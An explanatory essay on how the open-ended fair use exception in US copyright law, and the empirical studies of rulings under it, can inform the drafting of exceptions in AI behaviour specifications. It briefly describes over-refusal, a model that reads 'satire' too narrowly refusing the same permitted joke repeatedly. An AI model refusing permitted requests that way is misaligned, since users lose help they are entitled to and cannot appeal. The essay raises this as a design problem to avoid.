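# Teaching AI models to apply open-ended exceptions consistently: lessons from fair use rulings

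## Rules, exceptions and the fair use doctrine

A behaviour specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Some of the rules in these documents have no exceptions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists seven things Claude should never do, including giving serious help to anyone who wants to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Most rules do allow exceptions. A rule against some kind of writing, for example, usually has to leave room for a novelist, teacher or reporter with a good reason to ask for it.

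An open-ended exception names a purpose or calls for judgement, without listing every case it covers. Such exceptions are brief but hard to apply. Two people can both accept "except for satire" and still disagree about a particular request, and a model can give different answers when two users ask for the same thing in different words. A model applies an exception consistently if it gives the same answer to requests that differ only in ways that don't matter under the specification.

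Fair use is an open-ended exception in American copyright law. Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 permits some unlicensed uses of protected works, and federal courts have applied it since 1978. Scholars have collected and counted the rulings, so anyone who drafts exceptions for an AI model can see how courts have applied a famous one, although the comparison is only partly valid.

### Three ways to write an exception

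Suppose an AI model has the rule "do not write invented quotations attributed to real living people", with an exception for satire, education and news. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's models, similarly discourages persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures. A drafter could write the satire part of the exception in at least three ways.

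A closed list covers only the cases it names, with fixed conditions for each:

> The model may invent a quotation in a mock speech, sketch or comic poem if the person quoted holds national public office and the first line labels the text as satire.

A standard names considerations to weigh and leaves the result to whoever applies it:

> The model may write an invented quotation for satire. It should weigh how obvious the joke is, how public a figure the person is, whether a reader could mistake the quotation for a real one, and how much harm that mistake would cause.

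A decided example is a concrete request with the right answer and the reason for it, which then serves as a precedent for later requests:

A user asks for a speech in which the current finance minister announces that his dog has eaten the budget. The model should write it, because no reader would think the speech was real and the joke is about how the minister does his public job.

Now suppose that a user wants a comic song in which a living film star boasts about her tax return. A song is not on the closed list and a film star holds no office, so the list excludes the request on both counts. The standard probably allows it, but somebody has to weigh the considerations, and the star's tax affairs may be a more delicate subject than a minister's budget. The decided example doesn't directly cover this request, so the model has to work out whether the film star is like the minister in the way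 that mattered to the decision. It needs the stated reason to do that, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the decision depended on the minister's office, the absurdity of the dog or the speech format.

Developers already mix these forms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document made of hard rules, overridable defaults, "decision rubrics" for grey areas (standards, in the terms used above) and short worked examples, often of hard requests near a boundary. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a closed-list condition that lets the model reproduce song lyrics and poems only if they were first published before 1929. A few lines later, it gives a decided example about a birthday banner, with the rationale.

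### Section 107

Congress also mixed forms in section 107. The text, published by govinfo, the US government's document service, opens with a list of purposes: criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching (including multiple copies for classroom use), scholarship and research. The words "such as" before the list make these purposes examples, so unlisted uses like satire and parody can also qualify. A use with a listed purpose can still fail to qualify.

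What decides the matter is a standard. In judging whether the use of a work "in any particular case" is fair, a court must consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

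A closing sentence, which Congress added in 1992, makes clear that a work's being unpublished does not by itself rule out fair use.

Section 107 attaches no weights to the factors and sets no threshold for any of them, so there is no number of words that anyone may always copy. The factors "shall include" these four, so a court may add others. The law professor Barton Beebe analysed 579 fair use opinions from 1978 to 2019 and found that courts seldom do so, and that only about a fifth of the opinions cited the opening list of purposes to justify their result. Under the first factor, courts now routinely ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it gives the borrowed material a new purpose or character. Judges supplied that term, which does not appear in the section. Stanislaus State, a Californian university, makes the broader point in its copyright guide that solid definitions of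 fair use exist only in the case law.

The two sides in a fair use case face unequal stakes. A copyright holder who loses gives up control over that use of the work and any licence fee it would have brought. A defendant who loses can owe statutory damages instead of the holder's actual losses. The University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* puts statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

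### How a specification reaches a model

A judge reads section 107 and applies it, whereas a behaviour specification can shape a model's answer by three less direct paths.

Training is the deepest way a written rule can shape a model. The developer uses the text to produce, correct or select answers, then adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which the model criticises and revises its own responses against the principles in the constitution. After training, the model can act on a rule without being shown its text, but the tendency it has learned may not match that text. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind a change in the Model Spec, can teach behaviour that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation that real users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then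 go wrong on requests that look different.

A model's maker can also supply instructions at the time of use, and can change them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that its web and mobile apps give Claude such instructions at the start of every conversation. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes that one Claude model received a revised prompt three months after its original one, and that parts of the instructions remain unpublished. Companies that build products on a model add their own instructions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) calls these companies developers and ranks instructions by authority, so that a developer's instruction prevails over a user's and OpenAI's fixed rules prevail over both. Such instructions can help a model apply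 an exception by giving it context that the bare request lacks. For example, a humour magazine could tell the model that everything its staff request is satire.

The remaining path uses a grader, a second model that receives the specification, a request and an answer, and marks whether the answer complies. A developer can use those marks in training or report them as test results. The self-criticism that Fortune describes is similar, but one model fills both roles. A grader also has to interpret the specification. If it reads "education" to mean schools and the model under test reads it to mean anyone who wants to learn, the marks will show errors where there is only interpretive disagreement, the range of answers that reasonable interpreters give when they apply the same text to the same request.

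The documents also differ in their intended readers, since OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for humans, who are supposed to debate it, while Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution mainly for Claude. An exception that a committee of lawyers finds clear may need different wording, or more examples, before a model applies it as the lawyers would.

### Three requests

From here on, the test case is the rule on invented quotations, which has an exception for satire, education and news. Section 107 lists teaching and news reporting, and satire is close to two other purposes it lists, criticism and comment. Three requests show the kinds of cases the exception has to cover.

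Suppose a user asks for a parody speech in which a serving prime minister declares war on the weather. This is about as easy as such requests get, because the joke is obvious from the request and the model does not need to know who is asking. However, the user can still post one plausible sentence from the speech on its own. Whether the joke is obvious also depends on the reader, since a parody that nobody in the country would misread may fool people abroad who have never heard of the politician.

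The next user, who claims to teach sixteen-year-olds, wants a mock debate on rent control between two living party leaders, with each leader's lines written in that leader's own voice. The exception names this purpose, and the request is ordinary for a teacher. But the more the lines sound like the real people, the more useful they are in class and the more dangerous they are outside it. It is also unclear whether the class needs invented lines, since both leaders have presumably said plenty about rent control that a teacher could quote.

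Another user is writing a news story about an airport strike and asks for a quote in which the airport's chief executive, whom the user names, apologises to passengers. The exception's wording covers this request because it includes news, but its purpose weighs against allowing it, since a made-up quotation in a news report is very nearly what the rule exists to prevent. The case is even harder if the user only wants a placeholder until the press office calls back, or is setting an exercise for trainee reporters, which would also fall under education.

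A model's own honesty does not settle any of these. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speakers know are not the model's own views. A speech written to order is performative, so it does not deceive the user. The people at risk are outside the conversation, namely the person quoted and anyone who later reads the words without knowing where they came from.

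### Where the comparison with courts is weak

OpenAI likens the Model Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law to deal with messy or unforeseen cases. The texts are alike in that someone must apply words about purpose to facts the drafters never saw, but the conditions for doing so are very different.

A model decides immediately, while a fair use dispute can go through motions, a trial and an appeal. In Beebe's collection, 99 of the 435 cases produced more than one opinion. A court hears from both sides and usually has the finished work in front of it, often with some evidence of how the use affected the market. The model hears only from the requester. In the strike story, nobody represents the chief executive in the conversation, and the model has to judge the quotation before anyone has printed it.

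A model also cannot check facts about the user, whereas a court can demand documents and hear witnesses under oath. A model cannot tell a teacher from someone who merely types "I am a teacher", and OpenAI notes that it rarely knows the user's intent or what will happen to its answer. Askell and Carlsmith suggest generally giving people the benefit of the doubt, but declining if the help would do enough harm were the claim false. This is sensible, but while a court decides whether a particular defendant's use was fair, a model that follows this advice is closer to setting a policy for everyone who might send the same words, honest or not.

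AI models also handle far more cases than courts do. The 579 opinions Beebe studied span 42 years, or fewer than fourteen a year. OpenAI's 2025 text refers to hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare kind of request can come up millions of times. A trial judge's wrong ruling hurts the parties, and a higher court may reverse it. If a model has learned to interpret "satire" too narrowly, it will refuse the same permitted joke wherever it comes up (an error called over-refusal), and users cannot appeal the refusal. The model's answer also doesn't set a precedent for later conversations unless the developer adds the case to the specification or trains on it.

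Some of the differences favour the developer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, which is faster than any legislature would revise a copyright statute. A developer can also test a model in a way nobody can test a judge, by giving it the strike story a thousand times, replacing the chief executive with a pop singer, and counting how often the answer changes.

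## How predictable fair use rulings are, and what predicts them

Copyright scholars have complained for decades that nobody can tell in advance what section 107 permits. David Nimmer (2003), in *Fairest of them All and Other Fairy Tales of Fair Use*, studied the case law and concluded that relying on the four factors to reach a decision "often seems naught but a fairy tale". The law professor Neil Netanel (2011), in *Making Sense of Fair Use*, quotes that line along with similar ones from Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, who called fair use "the right to hire a lawyer", and from a court that called it "so flexible as virtually to defy definition". More recently, the litigator Dale Cendali, in *Litigating Fair Use*, described famous cases in which an appeal court reversed a trial judge's compelling opinion with one that sounded equally certain.

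Australia considered adopting fair use but decided against it because of the uncertainty. Israel adopted it in 2007, but its legislature also let a minister issue regulations on when a use qualifies. If critics are right that fair use is unpredictable, a standard is a poor way to write an exception for an AI model, since the answers would depend on who applied it. But much of what people believe about fair use comes from a few leading cases, some of which are famous because they were hard.

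### Counting ordinary opinions

*An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) was the first systematic count of fair use rulings. Beebe searched two large legal databases and gathered every federal opinion that made substantial use of the four factors, which came to 306 opinions from 215 cases. He recorded the overall result of each opinion, the judge's finding on each factor, and the findings on narrower questions, such as whether the use was commercial. Beebe (2020) extended the collection to 579 opinions from 435 cases. The findings were fairly easy to record because judges considered all four factors in 87.5% of the opinions, and in 77% of those since 2006 they stated outright which side, if either, each factor favoured.

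Fair use appeals produce reversals and dissents at ordinary rates for federal civil cases, which suggests that fair use is less erratic than its critics say. Beebe found that appeal courts reversed the trial court in 31.3% of their majority opinions on fair use, and that 11.3% of those opinions drew a dissent. Both rates fell after 2005, reversals from 33.8% to 27.3% and dissents from 14.1% to 6.8%, although there are so few appeals that the drop could be due to chance.

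A reversal rate of nearly a third is ordinary, but it may still worry a litigant who has just won at trial. The rate for all trial rulings should be lower, because losing parties choose which rulings to appeal and presumably choose the ones they think they can overturn. The dissent rate is the closest measure of interpretive disagreement in the record, because the judges on a panel apply the same text to the same case. It probably underestimates that disagreement, since the judges talk to each other before they vote and a judge with mild doubts may not bother to write a dissent.

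Fair use outcomes also depend less on the judge than one might expect. Beebe found no significant relation between outcomes and a judge's politics, age or race. Courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, found fair use in 47.8% of their opinions, against 36.6% elsewhere, but the gap is not significant if one counts only the last opinion in each case. Male judges did find fair use more often than female judges, in 43.1% of their opinions against 28.2%. Beebe has no explanation for this difference, which is only marginally significant once he controls for the facts of the cases.

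Defendants who claim fair use usually do not win. Of the 435 last opinions, 38.2% found fair use, 46.2% rejected it, and the rest left facts to be settled or gave mixed rulings. After a full trial before a judge, only about one defendant in four succeeded. Beebe suspects that this is partly because fair use is easy to plead once a defendant has been sued, so judges have to work through some hopeless defences. He tried to filter these out by dropping opinions that spent few words on fair use. Among trial and preliminary injunction opinions, the win rate was 36.8% where fair use took up at least a tenth of the text, and 45% where it took up at least two fifths. This filter is rough, because judges tend to write more when they accept the defence than when they reject it.

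### Findings that go with the result

For the question of what drives the outcome, Beebe used 354 "core" opinions. These settled the fair use question one way or the other, survived any appeal, and were not dissents or concurrences. The first factor (purpose and character of the use) and the fourth (effect on the market) nearly always matched the overall result:

| Judge's finding | Core opinions | Overall result matched |
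|---|---|---|
| Factor one favours fair use | 153 | 141 (92%) |
| Factor one disfavours fair use | 174 | 168 (97%) |
| Factor four favours fair use | 154 | 145 (94%) |
| Factor four disfavours fair use | 169 | 166 (98%) |

The third factor, the amount taken, also correlates strongly with the outcome, while the second, the nature of the work, correlates only weakly.

Scholars disagree about whether factor one or factor four has more influence on the outcome. The two are hard to separate because judges reached the same finding on both in 72.5% of the 579 opinions. In the 44 opinions where the two findings favored opposite sides, the outcome matched factor four half the time and factor one 36% of the time, which Beebe treats as weak evidence for factor four. Netanel thinks factor one usually decides the case before the court gets to factor four. Once a court calls a use transformative, it tends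 to hold that the copyright owner had no right to control the market for that use, so there is no harm to count under factor four.

Beebe himself doubts that factor four is a separate consideration. He thinks judges use it to weigh everything they have already said. Netanel reports that the law professor Matthew Sag expressed this doubt more harshly, comparing a 99% correlation in an empirical study to Saddam Hussein's winning 99% of the Iraqi vote.

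Judges regularly acknowledge that a factor weighs against their conclusion, which is evidence against the old suspicion that they decide first and then line up the factors to suit. Beebe calls this lining up "stampeding" and tested for it by taking the number of factors a judge found in favour of fair use and subtracting the number found against. A judge who lined up all four factors would score plus four or minus four. In the 78 core opinions since 1994 that found a use transformative, the average score was 1.99 and the most common was two.

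That is good evidence against wholesale stampeding but not against a milder kind. A judge can easily concede factor two, since hardly anyone thinks it decides cases. A judge could be candid about the minor factors and still make the first and fourth fit the outcome, and Beebe acknowledges that courts may feel a need to do this with factor one.

Among the narrower findings, transformative use was by far the strongest predictor of fair use. Beebe fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each finding changes the odds of a result while the others stay fixed. A finding that the use was transformative multiplied the odds of fair use by about 91. With every other finding absent, it raised the chance of fair use from 42% to 99%. A finding that the use was commercial cut the odds to about a third, but defendants still won 36.9% of the core opinions with that finding. Across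 versions of the model, the measure of fit ranged from 0.415 to 0.452, where 0 means the findings don't help predict the result and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Defendants did even better with parody, winning 23 of the 26 cases in which a court expressly found that they had made one. The last loss was in 1988. Twenty of the 23 winning parodies were commercial, so commercial use evidently did little harm to the defense. Here too, though, the category depends on the judge's own finding, so the 26 cases exclude defendants who claimed parody but failed to convince the court.

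### A worked prediction

Beebe gives figures on how well a single finding would predict the result in the 246 core opinions since 1994. That year, the Supreme Court adopted the idea of transformative use in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap version of a pop ballad.

| Judge's finding on the use | Held fair | Held not fair |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 75 | 3 |
| Not transformative | 6 | 95 |
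| Question not addressed | 32 | 23 |
| Unclear | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 128 |

Someone who knew nothing about the individual cases would do best to guess "not fair" every time, which is right in 128 of 246 opinions, or 52%. Guessing "fair" when the judge found the use transformative and "not fair" otherwise is right in 200 opinions, or 81% (75 in the first row, and 95, 23 and 7 in the next three).

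Defendants almost always win when a court finds their use transformative, but many also win without that finding. Of the rule's 46 wrong predictions, 43 are uses that a court held fair without finding them transformative. When the judge clearly said whether the use was transformative, the rule is right in 170 of 179 opinions, or 95%. In the other 67 opinions, it is right only 30 times, slightly worse than a coin toss.

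The 81% overstates how predictable rulings are. The judge decides whether the use is transformative and whether it is fair in the same opinion, so the rule predicts one of the judge's findings from another. A lawyer advising a client has to guess the first finding too. If the lawyer guesses right four times in five, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, the rule's accuracy in the 179 opinions with a clear answer falls from 95% to about 77%.

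Judges may also decide whether a use is fair before they decide whether it is transformative. Netanel reports Nimmer's suggestion that some judges use "transformative" simply as a synonym for "fair". The three opinions in the table that found a use transformative but not fair lend this some support, because in each the judge played down the finding that the use was transformative. One called the use "at least somewhat transformative", as if calling it simply "transformative" would have committed the court to ruling it fair.

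The concept is flexible enough to allow this. By Netanel's count, courts almost always ask whether the defendant used the work for a different expressive purpose. Of the 82 opinions from 1995 to 2010 that discussed the definition, only three accepted new expression without a new purpose. Courts therefore largely agree on the test, but that agreement leaves open how broadly to describe a purpose.

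In one of Netanel's examples, *Playboy* reprinted a model's high school yearbook portrait. The court described the photographer's purpose as making a gift for family and friends and the magazine's as informing and entertaining readers, so the purposes differed. Netanel points out that a court could as fairly have called both purposes biographical, in which case they would have matched.

Netanel still thinks precedent restrains judges, and cites general research on judicial behaviour which finds that both doctrine and ideology influence rulings. He is probably right, but judicial opinions alone can't prove it, because they contain only the reasons judges chose to publish.

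### Facts that a litigant can see before trial

Sag (2012), in *Predicting Fair Use*, tried to avoid the problem by ignoring the judges' labels. He studied more than 280 fair use cases that federal trial courts decided between January 1978 and May 2011, and asked which features visible to the parties before trial were associated with a win for the defendant. His data came from the opinions, court records, company databases and a directory of lawyers.

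Instead of "transformative", he uses a "creativity shift", which occurs when the plaintiff's work is creative and the defendant's use is informational, or the other way round. He also recorded whether the defendant copied all or part of the work, whether the use was commercial, and whether it was a "direct commercial use", meaning that the defendant put the work into a commercial product without adding any labour or creativity. Other variables were whether the work was unpublished, whether the parties came from different industries, whether each was a person or a company, and how experienced their lawyers were.

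The creativity shift was a robust predictor of fair use. Copying only part of the work also helped the defendant, though less. Sag notes that some defendants who copied whole works, such as search engines and plagiarism checkers, had very strong cases. Direct commercial use counted against the defendant, but commercial use in general made no detectable difference. *Reliable Sources?* (Travis, 2026) puts the success rate in Sag's data at about 40% overall and about 47% for defendants who made no direct commercial use.

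Sag's model predicted an average 38% chance of fair use. A creativity shift, the most useful single fact for a defendant, raised the chance to 62%, so a defendant with only that fact would still lose nearly four times in ten. Adding partial copying raised it to 68%, and adding a plaintiff who was a natural person raised it to 87%.

In Beebe's model, the judge's finding of transformative use raised the chance of fair use from 42% to 99%, a much larger jump than Sag's. The starting points aren't quite the same, since Sag's is an average over all cases and Beebe's is for a case with no other findings. Part of the difference in the jumps comes from the crudeness of Sag's measure. A rap parody of a ballad involves no creativity shift, because both works are creative, yet parodies nearly always win. The rest is probably due to the circularity in Beebe's figure. The true predictability of fair use,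 for someone who has the facts but not the opinion, presumably lies between the two.

Sag only partly avoids the circularity. He still had to learn most of the facts of each use from an opinion written by a judge who already knew the outcome. A judge who is about to rule for the defendant may well describe the use as informational. But whether someone copied a whole photograph, or whether the plaintiff is a company, is much harder to slant than whether a use has a new purpose.

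Courts find fair use more often when the copyright owner is an individual, although nothing in the four factors makes a use fairer for that reason. Anyone who expected courts to favor the weaker party would have predicted the opposite. Beebe found the same pattern, with odds of fair use about 4.6 times as high when the plaintiff was a natural person. Perhaps individuals bring weaker claims because they have less legal advice, or perhaps judges treat them differently. The counts can't show which explanation is right. The first would be harmless, but the second would be the kind of inconsistency that a developer wants to keep out of a model.

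Sag concludes that there is considerable evidence against the claim that fair use is incoherent, and that standards need not be less predictable than rules. His numbers support a moderate version of this conclusion. Fair use rulings are clearly not random, but the visible facts leave the outcome of many cases quite uncertain.

### The disputes that reach a judge

Both scholars studied litigated cases, which are an unrepresentative sample of uses. Most people who copy something never hear from the owner, and many others settle or give up. Netanel quotes Sag's list of what keeps a dispute going until a judge writes an opinion: uncertain law, unequal stakes, parties who expect different results, and "other quirks of human behavior".

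In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein predicted that if clear cases settle and only close ones go to trial, plaintiffs should win roughly half of those trials. On their theory, litigated fair use cases are harder than everyday ones, and the 81% figure would understate how predictable the doctrine is for ordinary uses.

But the win rates don't fit the theory well. Defendants won only about a quarter of the final bench trial opinions in Beebe's collection, far below the half that the theory predicts. Beebe suspects that hopeless defences explain this. If so, the collection contains many easy losses, which raise a predictor's accuracy. The collection also leaves out the vast number of online uses that owners tolerate because suing would cost too much, and the uses that people abandoned after receiving a threatening letter. Selection could therefore have raised or lowered the 81% figure,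 so it isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy on uses in general.

The 38% win rate needs the same caution because it covers only disputes that lasted long enough to produce an opinion. An AI model receives all kinds of requests, including harmless ones that nobody would sue over. If a model learned from the rulings that most claimed exceptions fail, it would be applying a pattern from litigation to people who mostly want something harmless, such as a funny speech.

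### Named purposes and recurring types of use

The purposes Congress listed at the start of section 107 mostly don't predict results. Judges cited the list to justify their decision in 21.6% of opinions, a share that Beebe notes has hardly changed since 1978. In another 3.3%, or 19 opinions, the judge counted the use's absence from the list against the defendant, although the list only gives examples.

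Netanel examined how the purpose of a use related to the outcome in opinions from 1995 to 2010. Parody, criticism of the author, biography, history, general social and political criticism, and copying for use in litigation all had a statistically significant association with findings of fair use. Advertising was associated with findings against fair use. Satire, news reporting, research and education had no significant association with either outcome.

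The exception for invented quotations names satire, education and news, and those purposes did little to predict who won in Netanel's sample. That is sobering, although a real effect can fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

One reason is that these words cover too much. The law professor Pamela Samuelson prefers to talk about many fair uses rather than one doctrine. In *Unbundling Fair Uses* (2009), she sorted the cases into narrower types and grouped the types by the policy they serve, such as free expression, new authorship or learning. As Netanel summarises her argument, a lawyer who compares a use with earlier cases in the same group can generally predict whether it is likely to be fair, though the four factors still matter on the facts of each case.

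Her findings on individual types of use are much more definite than any general statement about fair use could be. Courts have consistently allowed people to copy an entire work as evidence in a lawsuit, unless its author was hired to make it for possible use in litigation. They have also allowed companies to show a competitor's copyrighted material in comparative advertising, even though fair use defenses tend to fail for advertising in general.

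News reporting is a less secure basis for fair use than criticism or comment. According to Samuelson, news organisations tend to lose if they systematically copy more than the story needs, if they take material that a news service produces for licensing to them, or if they behave badly in getting the material. *The Nation* magazine did the last of these when it obtained President Ford's unpublished memoirs and used them to scoop a rival.

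Other scholars have noticed similar regularities. Travis cites Justin Hughes, who calls them the "sub rosa" rules of fair use because courts follow them without announcing them. One is that commercial reuse of an unaltered photograph is generally not fair. Another allows searchable databases that copy works without replacing them in the market. Congress wrote neither rule, but each is nearly as specific as an entry on a closed list of exceptions.

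Sorting cases by type cannot support predictions for types with too few cases, and a new technology starts with none. Netanel adds that narrow categories can hide changes common to all of them. Finding patterns in past cases by sorting them is also easier than putting a new case in the right group. No count in this literature tests Samuelson's groups on cases she had not already read, so the claim that they improve prediction is plausible but unmeasured.

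### Changes in how courts read the same words

Some of the apparent inconsistency in fair use rulings is change over time. Netanel compared 79 opinions from 2006 to 2010 with earlier ones. The share that considered transformative use, under that name or in equivalent words, rose from 73.9% in 1995–2000 to 87.2% in 2006–2010. Of 22 opinions from the later period that called a use transformative without qualification, 20 found it fair. A reader who mixes opinions from before and after this shift will see similar cases decided differently for no apparent reason.

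Netanel also reports that defendants' win rate in trial courts rose from 22.7% in 1995–2000 to 40.9% in the next five years and 58.3% in 2006–2010. This rise is less secure. To keep the comparison fair, he left out motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) made by only one side, since those tend to be clear cases for that side. Across all unreversed trial court opinions, the rate rose from 31.3% to 55.0%, then fell to 41.3%. Appeal courts showed no comparable rise. Beebe, with nine more years of opinions, found no clear trend in win rates and warned that the answer depends heavily on how one filters the data.

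Travis now argues that fair use is in decline. He compares federal decisions from 2009–2016 with those from 2017–2024, using the subject codes that the legal database Westlaw attaches to points in each opinion. He suggests that fair use declined because alarm about fake news after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election made courts less protective of free speech and more sympathetic to licensed, reliable media. In his view, the decline culminated in rulings in 2023 and 2024 on Andy Warhol's art and the Netflix series *Tiger King*.

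The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for that explanation on its own, because other things changed in the same years. Beebe found that photographs featured in 18 of the 25 trial court opinions of 2018 and 14 of the 27 in 2019, after a surge of lawsuits over pictures copied online. If Hughes is right that commercial reuse of unaltered photographs usually loses, more photograph cases would lower the success rate even if no judge had changed their mind. Separating a change in judges' views from a change in the mix of cases would require comparing each kind of case, such as photographs or parodies, before and after.

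### Consequences for a behaviour specification

An exception "for satire, education and news" gives a model about as much guidance as the opening list of purposes in section 107 gives a judge. It shows what the drafter had in mind but is unlikely to settle the hard requests. The reporter who wants an invented apology from the airport's chief executive and the teacher with the rent control debate both have a named purpose, but the case for helping the teacher is much stronger. A specification could give a purpose more force than section 107 does, since a court must weigh the four factors whatever the purpose is. The drafter would then have to state what the purpose permits and on what conditions, which is more detail than most lists of purposes contain.

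Sag's results suggest building those conditions from facts visible in the request. For invented quotations, these might include whether the text labels itself as fiction, whether the person quoted holds public office, whether the words contain a factual claim that a reader could believe, and whether the user intends to publish them as news. The user can lie about the last, but the model can read the others in the request itself. "Genuine satire" is a worse condition, since a model could decide to help and then call the request satire, much as a judge can decide that a use is fair and then call it transformative.

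If a model classifies a request as satire or not and then decides whether to write the quotation, the two will probably agree almost every time, and that agreement will mean as little as the 75 out of 78 in Beebe's table. A developer would learn more by having people record the visible facts of each request without seeing the model's answer, and then measuring how well those facts predict it. If the answers depend on something the specification doesn't mention, as fair use rulings seem to depend on whether the plaintiff is a person or a company, the developer has found either an inconsistency or a consideration that somebody forgot to write down.

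Samuelson's work suggests also organising the exception by type of request. Parody speeches by serving politicians, classroom debates between party leaders and placeholder quotations in news copy are each narrow enough to have a usual answer and a short list of factors that change it. For placeholder quotations, the list might begin with whether the draft clearly marks the words as invented. The broad standard would then decide fewer requests, but it would still have to cover those that fit no type, where the fair use record helps least.

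## Choosing between a closed list, a standard and decided examples

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the best-known account of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. The drafter of a rule, such as "do not drive above 55 miles an hour", does that work in advance, while the drafter of a standard, such as "do not drive at an excessive speed", leaves it to whoever decides the case. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply. A closed list is a rule in this sense, because its drafter has settled every case on it beforehand.

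Suppose a closed list costs $100 to write and $1 for each decision, while a standard costs $10 to write and $4 for each decision. After n decisions, the list has cost 100 + n dollars and the standard 10 + 4n, so the totals are equal at 30 decisions. The standard is cheaper for ten decisions ($50 against $110), and the list is cheaper for a thousand ($1,100 against $4,010). This is why Kaplow advises writing rules for situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards for rare or varied ones.

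Kaplow also considers the burden on people who want to obey the law. Under a standard, they have to predict what a judge will decide, so they may pay a lawyer or just guess.

Decided examples spread the work of writing a rule over time. The first court to apply a standard to a new kind of case must do the full 4 units of work, but if it publishes its reasons, the next similar case may take closer to 1. These decisions gradually form a rule, though only for the kinds of cases that have come up.

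### When a model applies the text

A model needs little more compute to read a page of considerations than a one-line condition. If both forms cost 0.01 per decision, the standard's total cost stays 90 lower however many decisions the model makes, because the list cost 90 more to write. On these numbers alone, a developer should write every exception as a standard.

But wrong answers cost something too. Suppose the standard leads to a wrong answer on 5% of requests and the list on 2%, and each wrong answer costs 1. The list then saves 0.03 per request and earns back the 90 after 3,000 requests. If each wrong answer costs 10, it takes only 300. In general:

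break-even number of requests = extra cost of writing the list ÷ (difference in error rates × cost of an error)

A popular model would soon receive more than 3,000 requests of a common type. So frequency still matters, but because of the errors rather than the effort of applying the text.

The list may also produce more errors, especially if requests vary a lot. The comic song about a film star's tax return falls outside the list in the first section, though it is probably harmless. If such requests are common, the list never makes up for the work of writing it, and its disadvantage grows with every request. A developer therefore needs to know how often each form goes wrong on real requests, which Kaplow's two costs don't measure.

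A standard also still creates some of the extra work for people that Kaplow had in mind. Staff have to check a grader's marks, and a company that builds a product on the model wants to know in advance what the model will refuse.

### Closed lists in Britain and the European Union

The British Copyright Act of 1911 permitted "fair dealing" for private study, research, criticism, review and newspaper summary. Any other purpose fell outside the exception, however fair the use. Britain did not add an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche until 2014.

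Those three words come from a 2001 EU directive, which lets member states permit such uses but does not define the terms. Like a closed list, the directive names specific cases, but it lacks the fixed conditions that would make them easy to apply, so the courts had to supply those conditions.

In *Deckmyn* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice defined parody, a listed exception. A Flemish nationalist politician had handed out calendars with a reworked comic-book cover, in which the mayor of Ghent threw coins to people in veils and people of colour. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery, but need not make fun of the work it borrows from. National judges still had to apply a standard alongside this definition, because the court told them to strike a fair balance between free expression and the owner's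 interests, including the owner's interest in not having the work associated with a discriminatory message.

Courts took longer to define "pastiche". In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk under a rap song, and Kraftwerk sued in 1999. In *Metall auf Metall* (2026), Klassen-Rock counts five proceedings in Germany's Federal Court of Justice, one in the Constitutional Court and two references to the EU court. According to the IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber defines the pastiche exception in EU copyright law* (2026), the second reference led to the first binding interpretation of the term, 25 years after the directive.

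Germany's pastiche exception took effect only in June 2021, so one undefined word doesn't explain all of this. For most of those years, the courts were considering other questions, such as whether a sample this short infringes at all. Schalast (2026), the law firm that represented Pelham, explains that the courts split the dispute into three periods, each governed by different law, and that Pelham had already won the commercially important first one.

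The court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (CJEU, 2026), gives the new definition. A pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements to engage in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it. The definition covers open imitation of a style, tribute, and humorous or critical engagement, but not concealed copying. The German court applied it on 3 September 2026 and found the sample lawful.

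"Artistic or creative dialogue" is a standard. The legal scholar Eleonora Rosati writes in IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) that several passages of the judgment, taken alone, could support very different readings. Schlinger (2026) reports in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander* that a Frankfurt appeal court was already dealing with the pastiche exception in another music case by late October.

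The definition's recognition test looks useful for AI models. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognise a pastiche, and nobody has to prove that the artist intended one. A model can judge whether someone who knows the finance minister would recognise a joke about him, even though it can't see the user's intentions. The test needs a change before it will work for invented quotations, because the people at risk from those are readers who don't know the minister.

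### Israel's change from a list to a standard

Israel inherited the British Act of 1911 and kept it until 2008, when its new copyright law took effect. Before then, its judges had interpreted the Act's closed list broadly. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered the case of a cartoonist who had put a near copy of Donald Duck in an old-fashioned kibbutz hat and called him Moby Duck. The list didn't mention parody or satire, so the court read "criticism" to include both. It borrowed the four American factors to decide whether the dealing was fair, and ruled against the cartoonist.

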